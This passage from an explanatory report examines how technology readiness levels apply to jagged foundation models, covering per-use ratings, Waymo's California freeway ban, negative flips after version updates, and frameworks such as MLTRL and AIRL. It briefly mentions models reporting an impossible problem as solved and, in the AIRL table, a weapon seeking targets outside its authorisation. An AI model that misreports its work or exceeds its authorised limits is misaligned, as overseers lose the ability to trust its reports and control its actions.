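The result of the minimum rule depends on how finely the team divides the abilities. Counting table entries might be split into short typed tables (level 7), long typed tables (4) and scanned tables with merged cells (2). The system's level then drops from 3 to 2, though the model hasn't changed. A team that treated all work with tables as one ability, and tested it mostly on short ones, might report a 6. For hardware, grouping makes no difference if each group takes the level of its lowest member. But teams often test a model's ability as a whole on a sample of tasks, and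 a good average score can hide the weak cases.

Adding an ability to a list can lower the minimum but never raise it. As a rough illustration, imagine that each ability on a list has a 2% chance of being a weak one, independently of the others. For a list of *k* abilities,

chance that none is weak = 0.98^k

The chance that a model has no weak ability is 82% for a list of 10 abilities, 13% for 100, and about one in 24,000 for 500. Real weaknesses tend to cluster, so the chance would fall more slowly, but a long enough list would still put every general model at the lowest level.

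On *Humanity's First Exam*, even the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got a few questions wrong nearly every time. If each question counted as a separate ability, the minimum rule would give Astra the same bottom rating as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which is wrong far more often, so the rating would be useless for choosing between systems. Most people would probably get the bottom rating too.

A team can avoid this only if it has a reason to leave abilities off the list, and the best reason is that the job doesn't need them. If the consultancy's clients never send scanned tables, the model's trouble with merged cells should not affect its rating for audit reports.

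### Raising the minimum by design

Engineers can also create the boundaries that a model lacks by giving its weak functions to tools, checks or people. The consultancy could have a short script count the table entries, if clients send tables in a format the script can read. Software has long been used to count rows, and this use is well tested, so the function could be at level 9 from the start. However, copying the script's results into the draft would be a new function that also needs testing. The table shows how the ratings might develop.

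| Function | Model alone | Script counts | Script counts, analyst reads charts, more trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Code review | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Chart reading | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Counting | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Copying results into the draft | Not needed | 5 | 7 |
| **Minimum** | **3** | **5** | **7** |

The system now meets the consultancy's policy, though the model counts no better than before. When a system has two ways of performing a function, the function can take the higher of their levels:

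system level = the lowest, over all functions, of the highest level among the ways of performing each function

This rule uses only the order of the levels, so relabelling them can't change which system ranks higher. It also describes what hardware programmes do when they arrange backups, as the Navy did for its P-8A patrol aircraft.

The higher level applies only if the system always uses the better method. If the model decides when to call the script, it may sometimes count without it, and the team would also have to rate how well it makes that decision. Running the script for every table would be safer.

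Checks are harder to rate than replacements, because a check only helps if it catches the errors the model makes. If a model miscounts one table in ten and a checker catches 90% of the miscounts, one table in a hundred will still be wrong. But if the checker is a second model that has trouble with the same tables, it may catch very few of the miscounts.

Human reviewers can also miss errors, as the Boston Consulting Group experiment with GPT-4 showed. An analyst who reads the chart before seeing the draft will therefore probably catch more errors than one who only checks whether the draft sounds right.

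Some weaknesses are hard to contain. The consultancy could have a program reject any draft containing a figure that the script did not produce, but it would miss a false claim that "most" of the tests failed. A tendency to accept false premises could affect the drafting, the code review and the chart reading, so no single tool could correct for it.

The new rating applies to the model, script and analyst together. A competitor that buys the same model and has it do all the work is still at level 3 for audit reports.

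## Rating a system for one use at a time

The consultancy's level 7 rating covers only audit reports. If its staff wanted the same model, script and analyst to write bids for new contracts, they would have to assess the system again, because a bid makes different demands on it. The most common remedy for jagged ability is to rate each use of a model separately and leave the model itself unrated.

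This remedy follows from GAO's rule that nobody can rate a technology above the lowest levels without knowing where it will be used. Under that rule, OpenAI could justify only a low level for GPT-6.2 Astra as a general product, even if one of its customers could justify level 9 for using it to read invoices.

OpenAI might object that Astra has a use, general assistance, and that its customers have proved it in operation. The rule doesn't prevent a developer from naming a use that broad, so readers need to know both the maturity level and how broad the stated use is.

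### Readiness and generality

*AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2020), a report for the European Commission, has a chart for each of 12 AI technologies, with TRL on the vertical axis and generality, or breadth, on the horizontal axis. Generality increases with the number of situations a technology has to handle and with how much conditions such as lighting or background noise may vary. Each technology has between three and six levels of generality, each with its own TRL.

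Household cleaning robots show why the second axis matters, since a single level for all of them would have misled buyers in 2020. Robots that only vacuumed floors or washed windows were then at TRL 9. Robots that had to handle varied objects, for example to fold laundry, were at TRL 3, and a robot that could do all of a home's cleaning was at TRL 1.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues first worked out each technology's steps of generality from its history and research literature. They then gave each step the highest TRL that any company or research team had reached by 2020, reasoning that competitors copy digital techniques quickly. A panel of 16 specialists reviewed the results. The charts show a range where the evidence was thin or opinions differed.

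Rating the best performer makes sense for policymakers who want to know what is possible. Buyers should be more careful, because a rating of 9 for one company's product is not evidence about a rival's.

The table shows part of the charts for three of the technologies.

| Technology | Narrower version | Intermediate version | Broadest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Rough automatic translation: 9 | High quality, restricted subjects: 1–3 | High quality, any subject: 1 |
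| Virtual assistants | Set written questions in one field: 9 | Spoken questions in many fields: 7–9 | Open-ended conversation that adapts to the user: 1–3 |
| Self-driving cars | Help with steering and braking: 9 | Self-driving in limited conditions: 5–7 | Driving with no human attention at all: 1–3 |

In all 12 charts, the narrowest version was at level 9 and the broadest was lower. The ratings are now out of date. Chatbots hold open-ended conversations in speech and writing, and firms routinely use automatic translation for ordinary business documents, though a poetry publisher would still want to test it first. Waymo's driverless taxis give more than half a million rides a week.

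Some of the ratings were debatable when they came out. The second edition of *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) put cars that need no driver within limited conditions at levels 4 to 7, but it also reported that Waymo had been running driverless taxis in the suburbs of Phoenix since late 2020. If the best company sets the level, Waymo arguably deserved a 9 for those suburbs, so "limited conditions" was still too broad a category to rate.

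### Why the curves slope downwards

The method produces part of the pattern. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues wanted each level of generality to contain everything in the level before it. A technology ready for the broad use is then ready for the narrow one by definition, so as generality increases, readiness can stay flat or fall but never rise. They also based the levels on each technology's history, which tends to put the versions engineers built first at the narrow end. A chart adds information about where readiness drops and how sharply. A steep drop may mean that researchers need a new idea, although splitting one level into several can make the same drop look gradual.

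Some of the scales are not really nested. Rough translation of any text is not a narrower task than excellent translation of weather reports, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues concede that their translation levels mix breadth with quality and with the amount of human help. The levels for cars mostly depend on how much the human still does. This is a flaw in the charts, but it also shows that the description of a use should specify the range of cases, how good the results must be, and what people will contribute.

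Nesting works badly for foundation models. In the 2022 edition, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues charted large multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text. They gave the models high levels for language tasks, 3 to 5 for tasks with other kinds of input, and 1 to 3 for reasoning and common sense. On a nested scale, a model can't be ready for reasoning before it is ready for pictures. But the models in *Humanity's First Exam* did better on mathematical questions than on visual ones. Mathematics is only one kind of reasoning, but this result is enough to contradict the nested order.

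Martínez-Plumed and colleagues considered a different layout, in which each cluster of tasks has its own TRL and no cluster contains another. They worried that developers could earn many high TRLs with very specific solutions, without making anything more general. That worry is fair for robots built for one chore each, but separate clusters probably describe a jagged model more accurately.

### One car, several ratings

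Car engineers already define an operational design domain for each automated function, meaning the roads, speeds, light, weather and other conditions they designed it for. The industry's levels of driving automation run from 0, where the human does everything, to 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out that one function can have different levels in different conditions. A lane-keeping system might be at level 4 on a motorway in good light, level 3 at night, and level 2 in rain, fog or snow.

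Waymo's record shows why it matters to rate a system for one use at a time. According to the company's own analysis, reported by Fortune in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. In November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) nevertheless barred the driverless cars from the state's freeways.

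The DMV acted after three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Despite that headline, the order applies only in California, and Waymo chose to suspend freeway rides elsewhere. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that, in another incident, a Waymo tried to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. Waymo says nobody was hurt. Similar incidents in the spring had already led to a restriction and a round of fixes, but the cars kept entering construction zones.

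Driverless service on city streets continued. According to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026), Waymo also said it would keep testing with trained specialists. The DMV does not use TRLs, but its decisions translate into them fairly easily. In the *AI Watch* version of the scale, level 8 includes certification by regulators, and assessors may have to reconsider a level 9 if general use reveals safety problems.

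| How the cars drive | Position in late November 2026 | Level this could support |
|---|---|---|
| City streets, no driver | Commercial service continues | 9 |
| Freeways, specialist on board | Waymo says testing will continue | 7 |
| Freeways, no driver | Barred in California until Waymo shows an effective fix | 7 at most |

Any single rating would have led to a worse decision. Under the minimum rule, the DMV would have had to take the taxis off city streets as well, although they appear to be safer there than human drivers. An average would have hidden the problem. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 runs past a construction closure, that the cars are ten times as dangerous as a human driver there, and that people crash equally often everywhere. If the cars have 0.18 times the human crash rate on all other miles, then overall

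relative crash rate = 0.9999 × 0.18 + 0.0001 × 10 ≈ 0.181

Waymo would report 81.9% fewer crashes instead of 82%.

The ban covers far more road than the construction closures where the fault occurs. The DMV could in theory have barred the cars only from those closures, but one can appear on any freeway overnight, and a car that fails to recognise a closure can't be trusted to stay out of it. The operator has to be able to enforce the boundary of a rated use without relying on the ability in doubt, as Waymo can when it keeps its cars off freeways, because freeways are on the map.

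Even a rating by road type is imperfect, because it assumes that road type is what matters. City streets have roadworks too, and whatever caused the freeway incidents may also affect the cars there, though a mistake at 25 miles per hour is usually less dangerous.

### How narrow a use has to be

Ideally, a system would perform equally well on every case within a rated use, so that its average would be a fair guide to each case. This is probably unattainable for foundation models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, even strong models often failed just one of four versions of the same task, and hardly any firm would describe a use more narrowly than a single task of that kind.

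Trying to get there by subdivision also becomes expensive. The parts supplier might divide its photographs by whether the parts overlap, whether they are shiny, whether the light is dim, whether the picture is blurred and whether the tray is crowded. Five yes-or-no conditions give 32 combinations. As the earlier calculation showed, a flawless trial of 300 photographs only limits the error rate to about 1%, so the supplier would need

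32 × 300 = 9,600 photographs

to establish that limit for every combination, and somebody would have to count the parts in all of them. Two more conditions would raise the number to 38,400.

Setting a high pass mark takes less work but can miss weaknesses. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues consider a face-recognition system that gets 70% of a benchmark right, with most of its errors on one kind of picture, such as noisy ones. They ask whether it has reached level 7 for the whole use or only for a narrower one, and suggest requiring something like 99% to avoid the problem. That would help, but if noisy pictures made up 1% of the benchmark, a system could fail on every one of them and still pass.

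It is more realistic to rate the system for a use narrow enough to sample. The supplier can draw a random sample of photographs from its own warehouse, though nobody could draw one of photographs in general. The model may still be much better at some of the warehouse pictures than others. The supplier then has to decide whether the remaining errors are acceptable, which depends on the consequences of a wrong count.

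Subdividing further is worthwhile only if staff can recognise the condition beforehand and would do something different as a result. Overlapping parts meet both requirements, because a worker can see them and count them by hand. If the model is weak on a pattern of pixels that nobody can spot, rating that pattern separately would not help.

Some ways of narrowing the rated use are unacceptable, even if they keep the rating high. In 2020 face recognition was at level 9 for clear frontal pictures taken in good light, which an airport can provide. But Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also cite evidence that accuracy varied with people's race and sex. An airport can't exclude some of its passengers from the rated use to keep the 9. It has to rate the system for everyone whose face will be scanned, and probably group by group.

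Some European research programmes ask applicants to reach a particular TRL, which can also tempt them to choose narrow uses for the wrong reasons. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn that researchers may solve a simplified problem in a carefully chosen domain, with many special adjustments. The resulting level is correct but of little interest to anyone outside that domain. In *RAIL*, Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) try to prevent this by rating each system at the breadth its description claims.

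Even for a well-chosen use, the rating depends on how the levels are worded. For level 5, *AI Watch* requires a test environment that is typical but "not necessarily stressing", so a team could reach that level without testing under the stressing conditions that the US Department of Defense asks for.

### Who rates thousands of uses

Assessing every use separately takes a lot of expert time. If a team of four experts needed a week for each use, a company with 200 uses would need 800 person-weeks of work, or about 17 years of one person's time. Some experts GAO consulted were already concerned that frequent assessments of ordinary programmes would take too long and cost so much that managers would stop doing them. GAO therefore lets programmes adapt its practices for routine self-assessments.

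A short trial would be enough for most uses of a foundation model. A firm that uses a model to suggest titles for internal memos can test it for an afternoon, because a bad title does little harm. The firm should save the full procedure for uses where errors could do serious harm or are hard to notice.

The work also has to go to people who know the use. Developers have the most expertise in testing models, but they don't know what the warehouse's photographs look like. Customers know their own work but may have nobody who can design a trial. Regulators such as the DMV can require evidence, but only for the few uses they license. A sensible compromise would be for developers to publish detailed results by type of task and condition, so that each customer could concentrate on how its own cases differ. Customers would still have to run some tests, since success in one department may not carry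 over to another.

Language models could do some of the rating. Vasquez and colleagues describe manual rating as slow, costly and inconsistent between raters, and they review several attempts to automate it. In one, Betancourt and colleagues trained language models on about 2,500 examples to estimate TRLs in conversation with the user. On eight real prototypes, their assistant matched the experts' rating four times and was one level off three times. That may be accurate enough to sort a long list of proposals, but if a policy requires level 7, an error of one level can change whether a system qualifies. An assistant that works from a developer's account also can't detect a weakness that the developer hasn't noticed.

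Rejecting unsuitable uses before anybody tests a model also reduces the work. Müller and colleagues' Use Case-Centered AI Readiness Level, an eleven-level scale that Vasquez and colleagues summarise, is meant for AI projects that are technically mature but fail in operation. Before technical implementation, it requires a definition of the problem in the field's terms, an audit of the data, and a check on legal compliance.

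This order would have helped the General Services Administration, which received a chatbot it had no requirement for. It could also help the parts supplier, because auditors of the warehouse's photographs would see how often parts overlap and could make sure the trial included enough such pictures. But auditors only find what they think to look for. They would miss a feature that people find unremarkable but a model has trouble with, so the supplier would still need a random sample.

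### When people go beyond the rated use

A rating that is right for a system's stated use may not fit how people use it. In 2022, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues described Tesla's Autopilot as a driver-assistance system that kept a car's speed and lane while the driver watched the road, and they put this type of system at TRL 9 "despite misuse by some users". Some drivers had relied on Autopilot too much, with fatal consequences. That rating is defensible for a car with an attentive driver, but a regulator should probably also ask for one that covers everyone who buys the car, including drivers who stop paying attention.

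The definition of level 4 driving automation offers a stricter solution. When a car reaches the limit of its design domain, it must be able to bring itself to a state of minimal risk, for example by stopping safely, without relying on a person to take over. A foundation model would need a similar response to requests outside its rated use, such as declining them or passing them to staff. Since models rarely decline the questions they get wrong, a firm shouldn't assume that a model will detect when a request is beyond its abilities.

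Even occasional use of a system for purposes outside its rating can cause most of its errors. Suppose a shop rates a chatbot for questions about its products, and the chatbot gets 1% of those wrong. But 5% of all the questions customers ask are about tax and contract law, and the chatbot gets 40% of those wrong.

overall error rate = 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%

About two thirds of the wrong answers then come from questions that the rating never covered.

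*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on military AI, treats this partly as a problem of training. It proposes checking the readiness of the operators as well as the technology, because people may trust an AI so much that they miss its mistakes, or so little that they refuse to use it. A shop can't train its customers the way an army can train its operators and test whether they know when to rely on the system.

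The shop can restrict what customers ask, though. It could replace the chatbot's open text box with a search of its product pages, but it would lose some of the convenience that made it want a chatbot. The parts supplier can restrict its model's inputs more easily. If it connects the model only to the warehouse camera and gives staff nowhere to type, the model will receive only photographs from the warehouse.

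## When a new version changes the rating

Even a model that receives only photographs from the warehouse can lose its rating if its developer replaces it with a new version. TRLs make little allowance for this because they assume that evidence accumulates. Once engineers have shown that a part works at level 5, they build a more finished form of it for level 6 and assume the earlier results still hold. This is usually safe with hardware, because the new prototype works on the same principle as the old one and the level 6 tests recheck much of what was tested before, under harder conditions.

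A developer may make a new version of a foundation model by training one from scratch or by training the old one further on different data. Either can alter abilities that nobody meant to change, so the new version may not be a more finished form of the old one. If the supplier has switched to the new version, its trial of the old one may no longer be good evidence of what its system can do.

### How long a rating lasts

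GAO describes a readiness assessment as a snapshot, and some of the one to six months a rating lasts will pass before anybody uses it. The report can take several weeks to finish after the assessment, and GAO wants decision makers to have it well before they decide, so a rating that lasts one month could expire before the decision.

Hardware programmes can tolerate this because their designs eventually settle. GAO notes that these programmes don't usually assess technologies after production starts, unless they are planning an upgrade or replacing obsolete parts. Developers of foundation models may keep upgrading their models for as long as they sell them.

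### Proven technology in a new place

A technology that has worked for years can become critical again. GAO calls these heritage technologies and lists the changes that put their record in doubt: a new form, fit or function; a different environment; or a different manufacturing process. Retraining a model changes the manufacturing process, even if the product's name and use stay the same.

NASA's best-practices guide turns this into a flow chart. An element counts as heritage only if it has already delivered the required performance in operation, in the same form, and in an environment at least as harsh as the new one. Its manufacturing process must also be the same, and the rest of the system must be able to accept its interfaces. How far the level drops depends on the new requirements, and the flow chart doesn't specify it. In the guide's Venus example, the level falls to 4.

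The appendix to NASA's systems engineering handbook instead sets a default of level 5 for a proven technology in a new design and environment. Engineers can raise the rating to 6 or 7 if they find the changes are small, but the technology "is no longer at TRL 9". The best-practices guide adds that a new technology needs an assessment even in a familiar environment when it replaces an obsolete one that was at level 9. A firm is in this position whenever its supplier retires the AI model it uses.

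GAO's *Space Acquisitions* (2006) examined six US space programmes, four of which had counted on saving money by building on existing satellites. None got the savings, because the old systems proved less useful than expected once engineers understood the new requirements. SBIRS High, a missile-warning programme, had chosen a commercial satellite body. The spacecraft then grew more than 59% heavier, and the programme had to develop its own body because the commercial design, though as good as before, no longer suited the job. The Aerospace Corporation, which advises the US government on space systems, warned in a 2013 report that if nobody revisits a decision to reuse hardware, the need for changes may become clear only in orbit.

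New evidence can also lower a level even when the technology hasn't changed, as happened after further tests in NPOESS, the weather-satellite programme. GAO's *Assessments of Selected Major Weapon Programs* (2006) put the programme's likely cost at about $9.7 billion, up from $6.5 billion, and reported that the first launch had slipped by 17 months. One downgrade can't account for all of the added cost and delay. The programme office blamed continuing technical problems, including the development of key sensors, and attributed the delays partly to congressional budget cuts.

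Testers may find a weakness in a model that earlier tests missed. If a model that counted correctly in March miscounts in June, either the March test was too easy or the model has changed. Testers can tell which only if they recorded the exact version they tested in March and can still run it.

### Changes behind a product name

Developers often sell a model under a general name that refers to the newest version. Even a numbered name may not guarantee a particular version. Kelly and colleagues found that requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash went to its successor. Many developers also offer fixed versions but eventually retire them, so customers can only postpone an update. A firm that runs an openly published model on its own machines can keep it for as long as it likes. The model's rating may still stop being valid, because an unchanged model will keep giving last year's voting deadlines unless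 it can look up the new ones.

Customers change their systems too. If the consultancy rewrites the instructions for its audit reports or lets the model call a new search tool, it has a different system, even though the developer hasn't changed the model.

Worries about silent updates go back to *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. At first, they found that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. But every number in the test was prime, so the score measured only how often the model answered "prime". When they added numbers that weren't prime, they found a smaller fall, from 84% to 51%.

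### Losses inside a rising average

Researchers call a case a negative flip if the old version got it right and the new version gets it wrong.

negative flip rate = cases that went from right to wrong / cases the old version got right

Suppose the parts supplier has 1,000 test photographs, of which the old version counts 900 correctly and the new version 930. The new version may have gained 30 photographs and lost none, or it may have gained 80 and lost 50, a negative flip rate of 50/900, or 5.6%. The average is the same either way, and even the jaggedness index could improve. But in the second case, staff who had learned which photographs they could trust the system to count would now be wrong about 50 of them.

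Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates of small, openly published models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, they found 10 to 17 problems per update that the old version solved and the new one failed (negative flips). No old version solved more than 125 problems in the comparison, so each of these updates lost at least 8% of the old version's correct solutions.

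Some of the losses were on easy questions. One describes a teacher who gives five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, each with 15 students who pay $15 apiece. Qwen2.5 correctly calculated that she earns $7,425 a week. Its successor, Qwen3, with its reasoning mode switched off, answered $2,925. That is the income from 13 classes instead of 33, apparently because it counted only one weekday.

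Sheng and Lu also looked for signals that predict which answers an update will break, but no signal was best for every task or every update. In a proof of concept, they used such signals to send risky cases back to the old model. A firm could do the same only if the old model were still available and the firm could inspect the internals of both models. Companies that sell models as an online service don't usually allow that inspection.

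Commercial models also lose correct answers. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of four model families grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3. They gave every version the same two sets of instructions and compared the grades with human ones. One set asks for a grade directly, and the other makes the model check how well the passage answers a list of questions. The table shows how often the models matched the human grade exactly on one of the two test collections.

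| Update | Direct grading | Question list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 39.0% to 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 3.5 | 46.8% to 54.1% | 52.1% to 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 58.1% to 42.8% | 47.9% to 15.2% |
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen3.5-9B | 42.8% to 36.1% | 15.2% to 56.4% |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 23.0% to 35.9% | 14.1% to 31.1% |

The update to GPT-5 Mini lowered the match rate by 20 points with one set of instructions and raised it by six with the other, so a firm can't rely on somebody else's test of the same update. The Gemini update raised the match rate with both sets. Yet with direct grading, the newer version misgraded 5.7% of the cases that the older one had graded correctly.

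Yu and colleagues traced some of these losses to newer versions that applied the criteria too strictly or gave one aspect too much weight, which is not a loss of ability. Human grades are also judgements, and a firm could probably recover some of the difference by rewriting its instructions. But its system is worse at the job until it has done that and tested the result.

Other apparent losses are noise. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) found two performance gaps between versions, each based on a single run of the older model. When the researchers repeated the runs about a day later, only one gap held. Such false alarms are common with an inconsistent model. If it gets each of 1,000 cases right 95% of the time, at random, then two runs of the same version will produce

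1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 48 negative flips

although nothing has changed. A firm should therefore run the old version twice as well, to see how many flips it gets without an update.

### Keeping a rating through an update

The strictest policy is to reset the level at every new version. Under NASA's default, the consultancy's audit system would go from level 7 back to 5, because drafting, code review and copying results into the draft all depend on the model and would go back to 5. Counting would stay at 9, because a script does it, and chart reading at 8, because an analyst does it. If a new trial took two months and a new version arrived every four months, the consultancy could use the system for clients only half the time.

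Resetting the rating makes sense when a developer has replaced the whole model, and MLTRL, a readiness framework written for AI, provides for moves back down the scale. Resetting it after a minor fix is excessive and gives firms a reason to stay on old versions with known faults.

A policy that takes less work is to keep the level if the new version passes a regression set, a fixed collection of cases already run on the old version. Software teams rerun such tests whenever they change their code, and they can add tests for the parts they changed. Nobody can list the abilities that retraining has affected, so the set has to cover the whole rated use, including tasks that look too easy to test. It also needs cases with different right answers, or a change in the model's default answer will look like a change in ability, as could have happened with the prime numbers.

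A fixed test set becomes less useful over time. If a team keeps adjusting its system until it passes, each pass is weaker evidence than the last. A set that testers built around the old version's weak spots may also miss the new version's.

Medical regulators have had to deal with the same problem. In the United States, a significant change to a medical device can require a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is impractical for software that its maker retrains often. A 2022 law lets the maker submit a predetermined change control plan for approval in advance. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three documents:

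1. A description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
2. A modification protocol sets out how the maker will gather data, retrain the software, test it and release it, with the pass marks fixed beforehand.
3. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. It can't release a version that fails the agreed tests, and any change outside the plan is subject to the normal rules. For example, the maker of a program that flags collapsed lungs on X-rays might plan to retrain it for two more brands of scanner. The protocol could require the new version to find at least as many collapsed lungs as the old one on every brand already covered, when tested on images not used in training.

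This works best for a model with one task, whose maker controls the training and can say what will change. A new version of a general model can change everything at once, and its customers have no say in it. They can still borrow the idea of fixing the tests before they see the new version. The parts supplier might agree to switch only if the new version passes on four groups of photographs, with several tries at each:

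- 300 archived photographs that the old version always counted correctly, with no errors allowed
- 300 photographs drawn at random from the past month's work, with an error rate no higher than the old version's
- photographs of overlapping, shiny or badly lit parts, with a separate pass mark for each kind
- photographs that look too easy to fail, such as an empty tray or a single bolt

The random sample matters most for a jagged model, because the supplier can't know the weak spots of a version that doesn't exist yet. The first test may be too strict. By the rule of three, 300 photographs without an error would put an upper limit of about 1% on the loss rate for such photographs. But a new version that loses only one in 500 would fail the test 45% of the time, since 0.998^300 is about 0.55. The supplier would need about 475 photographs to allow one error and keep the same limit.

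Developers can make a new version more likely to pass such tests. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that limits negative flips to zero or a fixed rate during training. Its own method lets a model decline questions that have no answer, and sets the threshold for declining by checking how many correct answers the model would lose on a separate set of images. A developer can check such a limit only on its own test cases, so the supplier would still have to test the new version on the supplier's own photographs.

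The supplier also needs a period when both versions are available. If the developer retires the old version on the day it releases the new one, staff will have to count the parts by hand until the tests are finished.

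## Readiness frameworks written for AI

The parts supplier could handle updates more easily with a rating procedure designed for models that change. Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL), one of the first readiness scales written for AI, has such a procedure. Lavin and Renard (2020) set out a first version in *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML*, and Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) developed it further in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*. They consider NASA's process overkill for most machine learning, but they also think most teams do too little, testing a model on a few curated datasets and putting it straight into a product.

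### Reviews, cards and steps back

MLTRL can rate a model, a data pipeline, a piece of software or a combination of these. Its ten levels run from an idea to a product in use.

| Level | Stage | What the team has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First principles | An idea with sound mathematics behind it |
| 1 | Goal-oriented research | Small experiments on sample data |
| 2 | Proof of principle | Results in a simulated setting or on benchmarks |
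| 3 | System development | Code that other people can build on |
| 4 | Proof of concept | A demonstration on real data |
| 5 | Capability | A model that works as one module of a larger process |
| 6 | Application development | Product-quality code, made robust for the intended uses |
| 7 | Integration | Passed tests inside existing production systems |
| 8 | Flight-ready | The final system working under expected conditions |
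| 9 | Deployment | Monitoring in use, and a route for users' feedback |

A team moves up a level by passing a review. The head of the research team reviews level 0 alone, engineers join the panel at level 3, and the level 8 panel represents everyone with a stake in the product. A system takes the level of its lowest-rated part, as under NASA's rule.

The team also keeps a TRL card, a short summary of the evidence and its limits. Lavin and colleagues reproduce one for a program that helps pathologists examine brain tissue. The program is at level 4, with more than 97% accuracy on the five main types of brain cancer. According to the card, a human expert must take part, nobody has validated the program for other diseases, and its images must come from exactly the same sensor as the training images. A hospital about to replace its scanner would learn from the card that the model needed retraining.

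Lavin and colleagues call a planned step down the scale a switchback. Any change to a component of a deployed system sends it back to level 7 or lower, where the team runs the new version on a "golden dataset", a fixed set of cases for comparing successive versions. This dataset is close to the regression set that the parts supplier needs. The step down can be smaller than under NASA's default, which is a return to level 5. Teams also use switchbacks to apply lessons from use. In a project on defects in metal surfaces, moving the system from one site to another upset the balance between missed defects and false alarms, so the team added a check for this to its automatic tests.

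Another of their projects was a phone app that recognises rubbish for recycling. The team used a ready-made recognition model, so the project started at level 4. By level 6 the team had concluded that real photographs alone could not cover the variety of rubbish, so it built a generator of artificial images that could vary the lighting, the camera, the background and the number and position of objects. At level 7 it designed tests for the effects of rare kinds of rubbish and labelling mistakes. Lavin and colleagues explain that a slight decline in the recognition model's accuracy may barely affect the later steps until an uncommon photograph causes the whole app to fail.

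A firm could follow the same procedure with a foundation model, but it would start at level 4, where Lavin and Renard place ready-made models. This skips the two levels at which researchers study a model's properties in isolation and look for corner cases. The developer may have done that work, but for its own purposes, and the firm is unlikely to see all the results.

The tests at level 7 do cover particular scenarios and slices of the data, which is where a weak spot would show up. But the team picks them with the help of a risk table, in which

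risk = chance of failure × value

and the value is a whole number from 1 to 10. Suppose a team gives a value of 8 both to interpreting engineering drawings and to counting the bolts in them. It guesses that the model will fail at interpretation 10% of the time and at counting 1% of the time. The risks are then 0.8 and 0.08, so interpretation gets most of the tests. If the model in fact miscounts half the time, the risk for counting is 4, and counting should have come first. The formula is sensible, but it depends on the number that people are worst at guessing for a jagged model.

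Lavin and colleagues call MLTRL "proven". Their evidence is their own projects, which they recount level by level, noting what would probably have gone wrong without MLTRL. They don't compare these projects with similar ones that teams ran differently. The European Defence Agency has set out very similar levels in an annex on AI frameworks, so other organisations evidently find the scale usable, but this doesn't show that it prevents failures.

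### Conditions around the model

Other researchers have kept TRLs and added conditions to them. *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (Browne, Pike and Bailey, 2024) introduces an AI Readiness Level (AIRL) for national security. A system can move up the AIRL scale only if it also meets minimum standards of alignment, justified confidence, governance, human readiness and data readiness. It can therefore be at TRL 9 and still have a very low AIRL.

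It is unclear how often real systems would fall short. Browne and colleagues say in their abstract that they applied the scale to "hypothetical AI systems", which often did poorly on the added criteria despite high TRLs. Vasquez and colleagues, who review the work in *RAIL*, describe the cases as commercially mature systems at TRL 9, some of which scored as low as AIRL 1. Both descriptions could be right if the hypothetical systems were modelled on real products. But whoever invents a hypothetical system also decides how good its data and governance are, so its score can only illustrate the scale's rules, not show that products on the market are unready.

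In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey explain how assessors might judge the five conditions. The table gives examples of the failures they have in mind.

| Condition | What assessors look at | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Whether hostile tests can make the system break its limits | A weapon seeks targets outside its authorisation |
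| Justified confidence | Error rates in many conditions, including extreme ones | Target recognition works in clear weather but not in fog |
| Governance | Records, monitoring, and a way to shut the system down | The military can't inspect or update a model it has bought |
| Data readiness | Whether the data cover the mission | A drone trained on summer images has to fly in winter |
| Human readiness | Operators' training and their conduct in exercises | Commanders follow a planning tool blindly |

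This version covers only narrow AI, meaning systems that do specific tasks under human supervision. Browne and Bailey expect tests or a look at the training data to reveal uneven performance, such as an image classifier that works in the laboratory but not at dusk. The developers then collect pictures taken at dusk and retrain the classifier, or commanders accept it with a written restriction on when to use it.

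These remedies work when the developer controls the training data and can name the weak condition. A customer of a foundation model usually can't find out how many pictures of dusk it was trained on. More data might not help either, as Tsiokos found with his small networks. And nobody can restrict a system's use in a weak condition they haven't identified.

Browne and Bailey give few numbers. They would not accept a system that fabricated 10% of its answers, but they say the acceptable rate depends on the mission. They would also let a system into service with one condition only partly met if the need were urgent and the shortfall known. Commanders probably need that freedom, but it means two assessors could follow the same instructions and reach different verdicts. They argue that tools for judging each condition already exist, but they don't report a trial on a real system.

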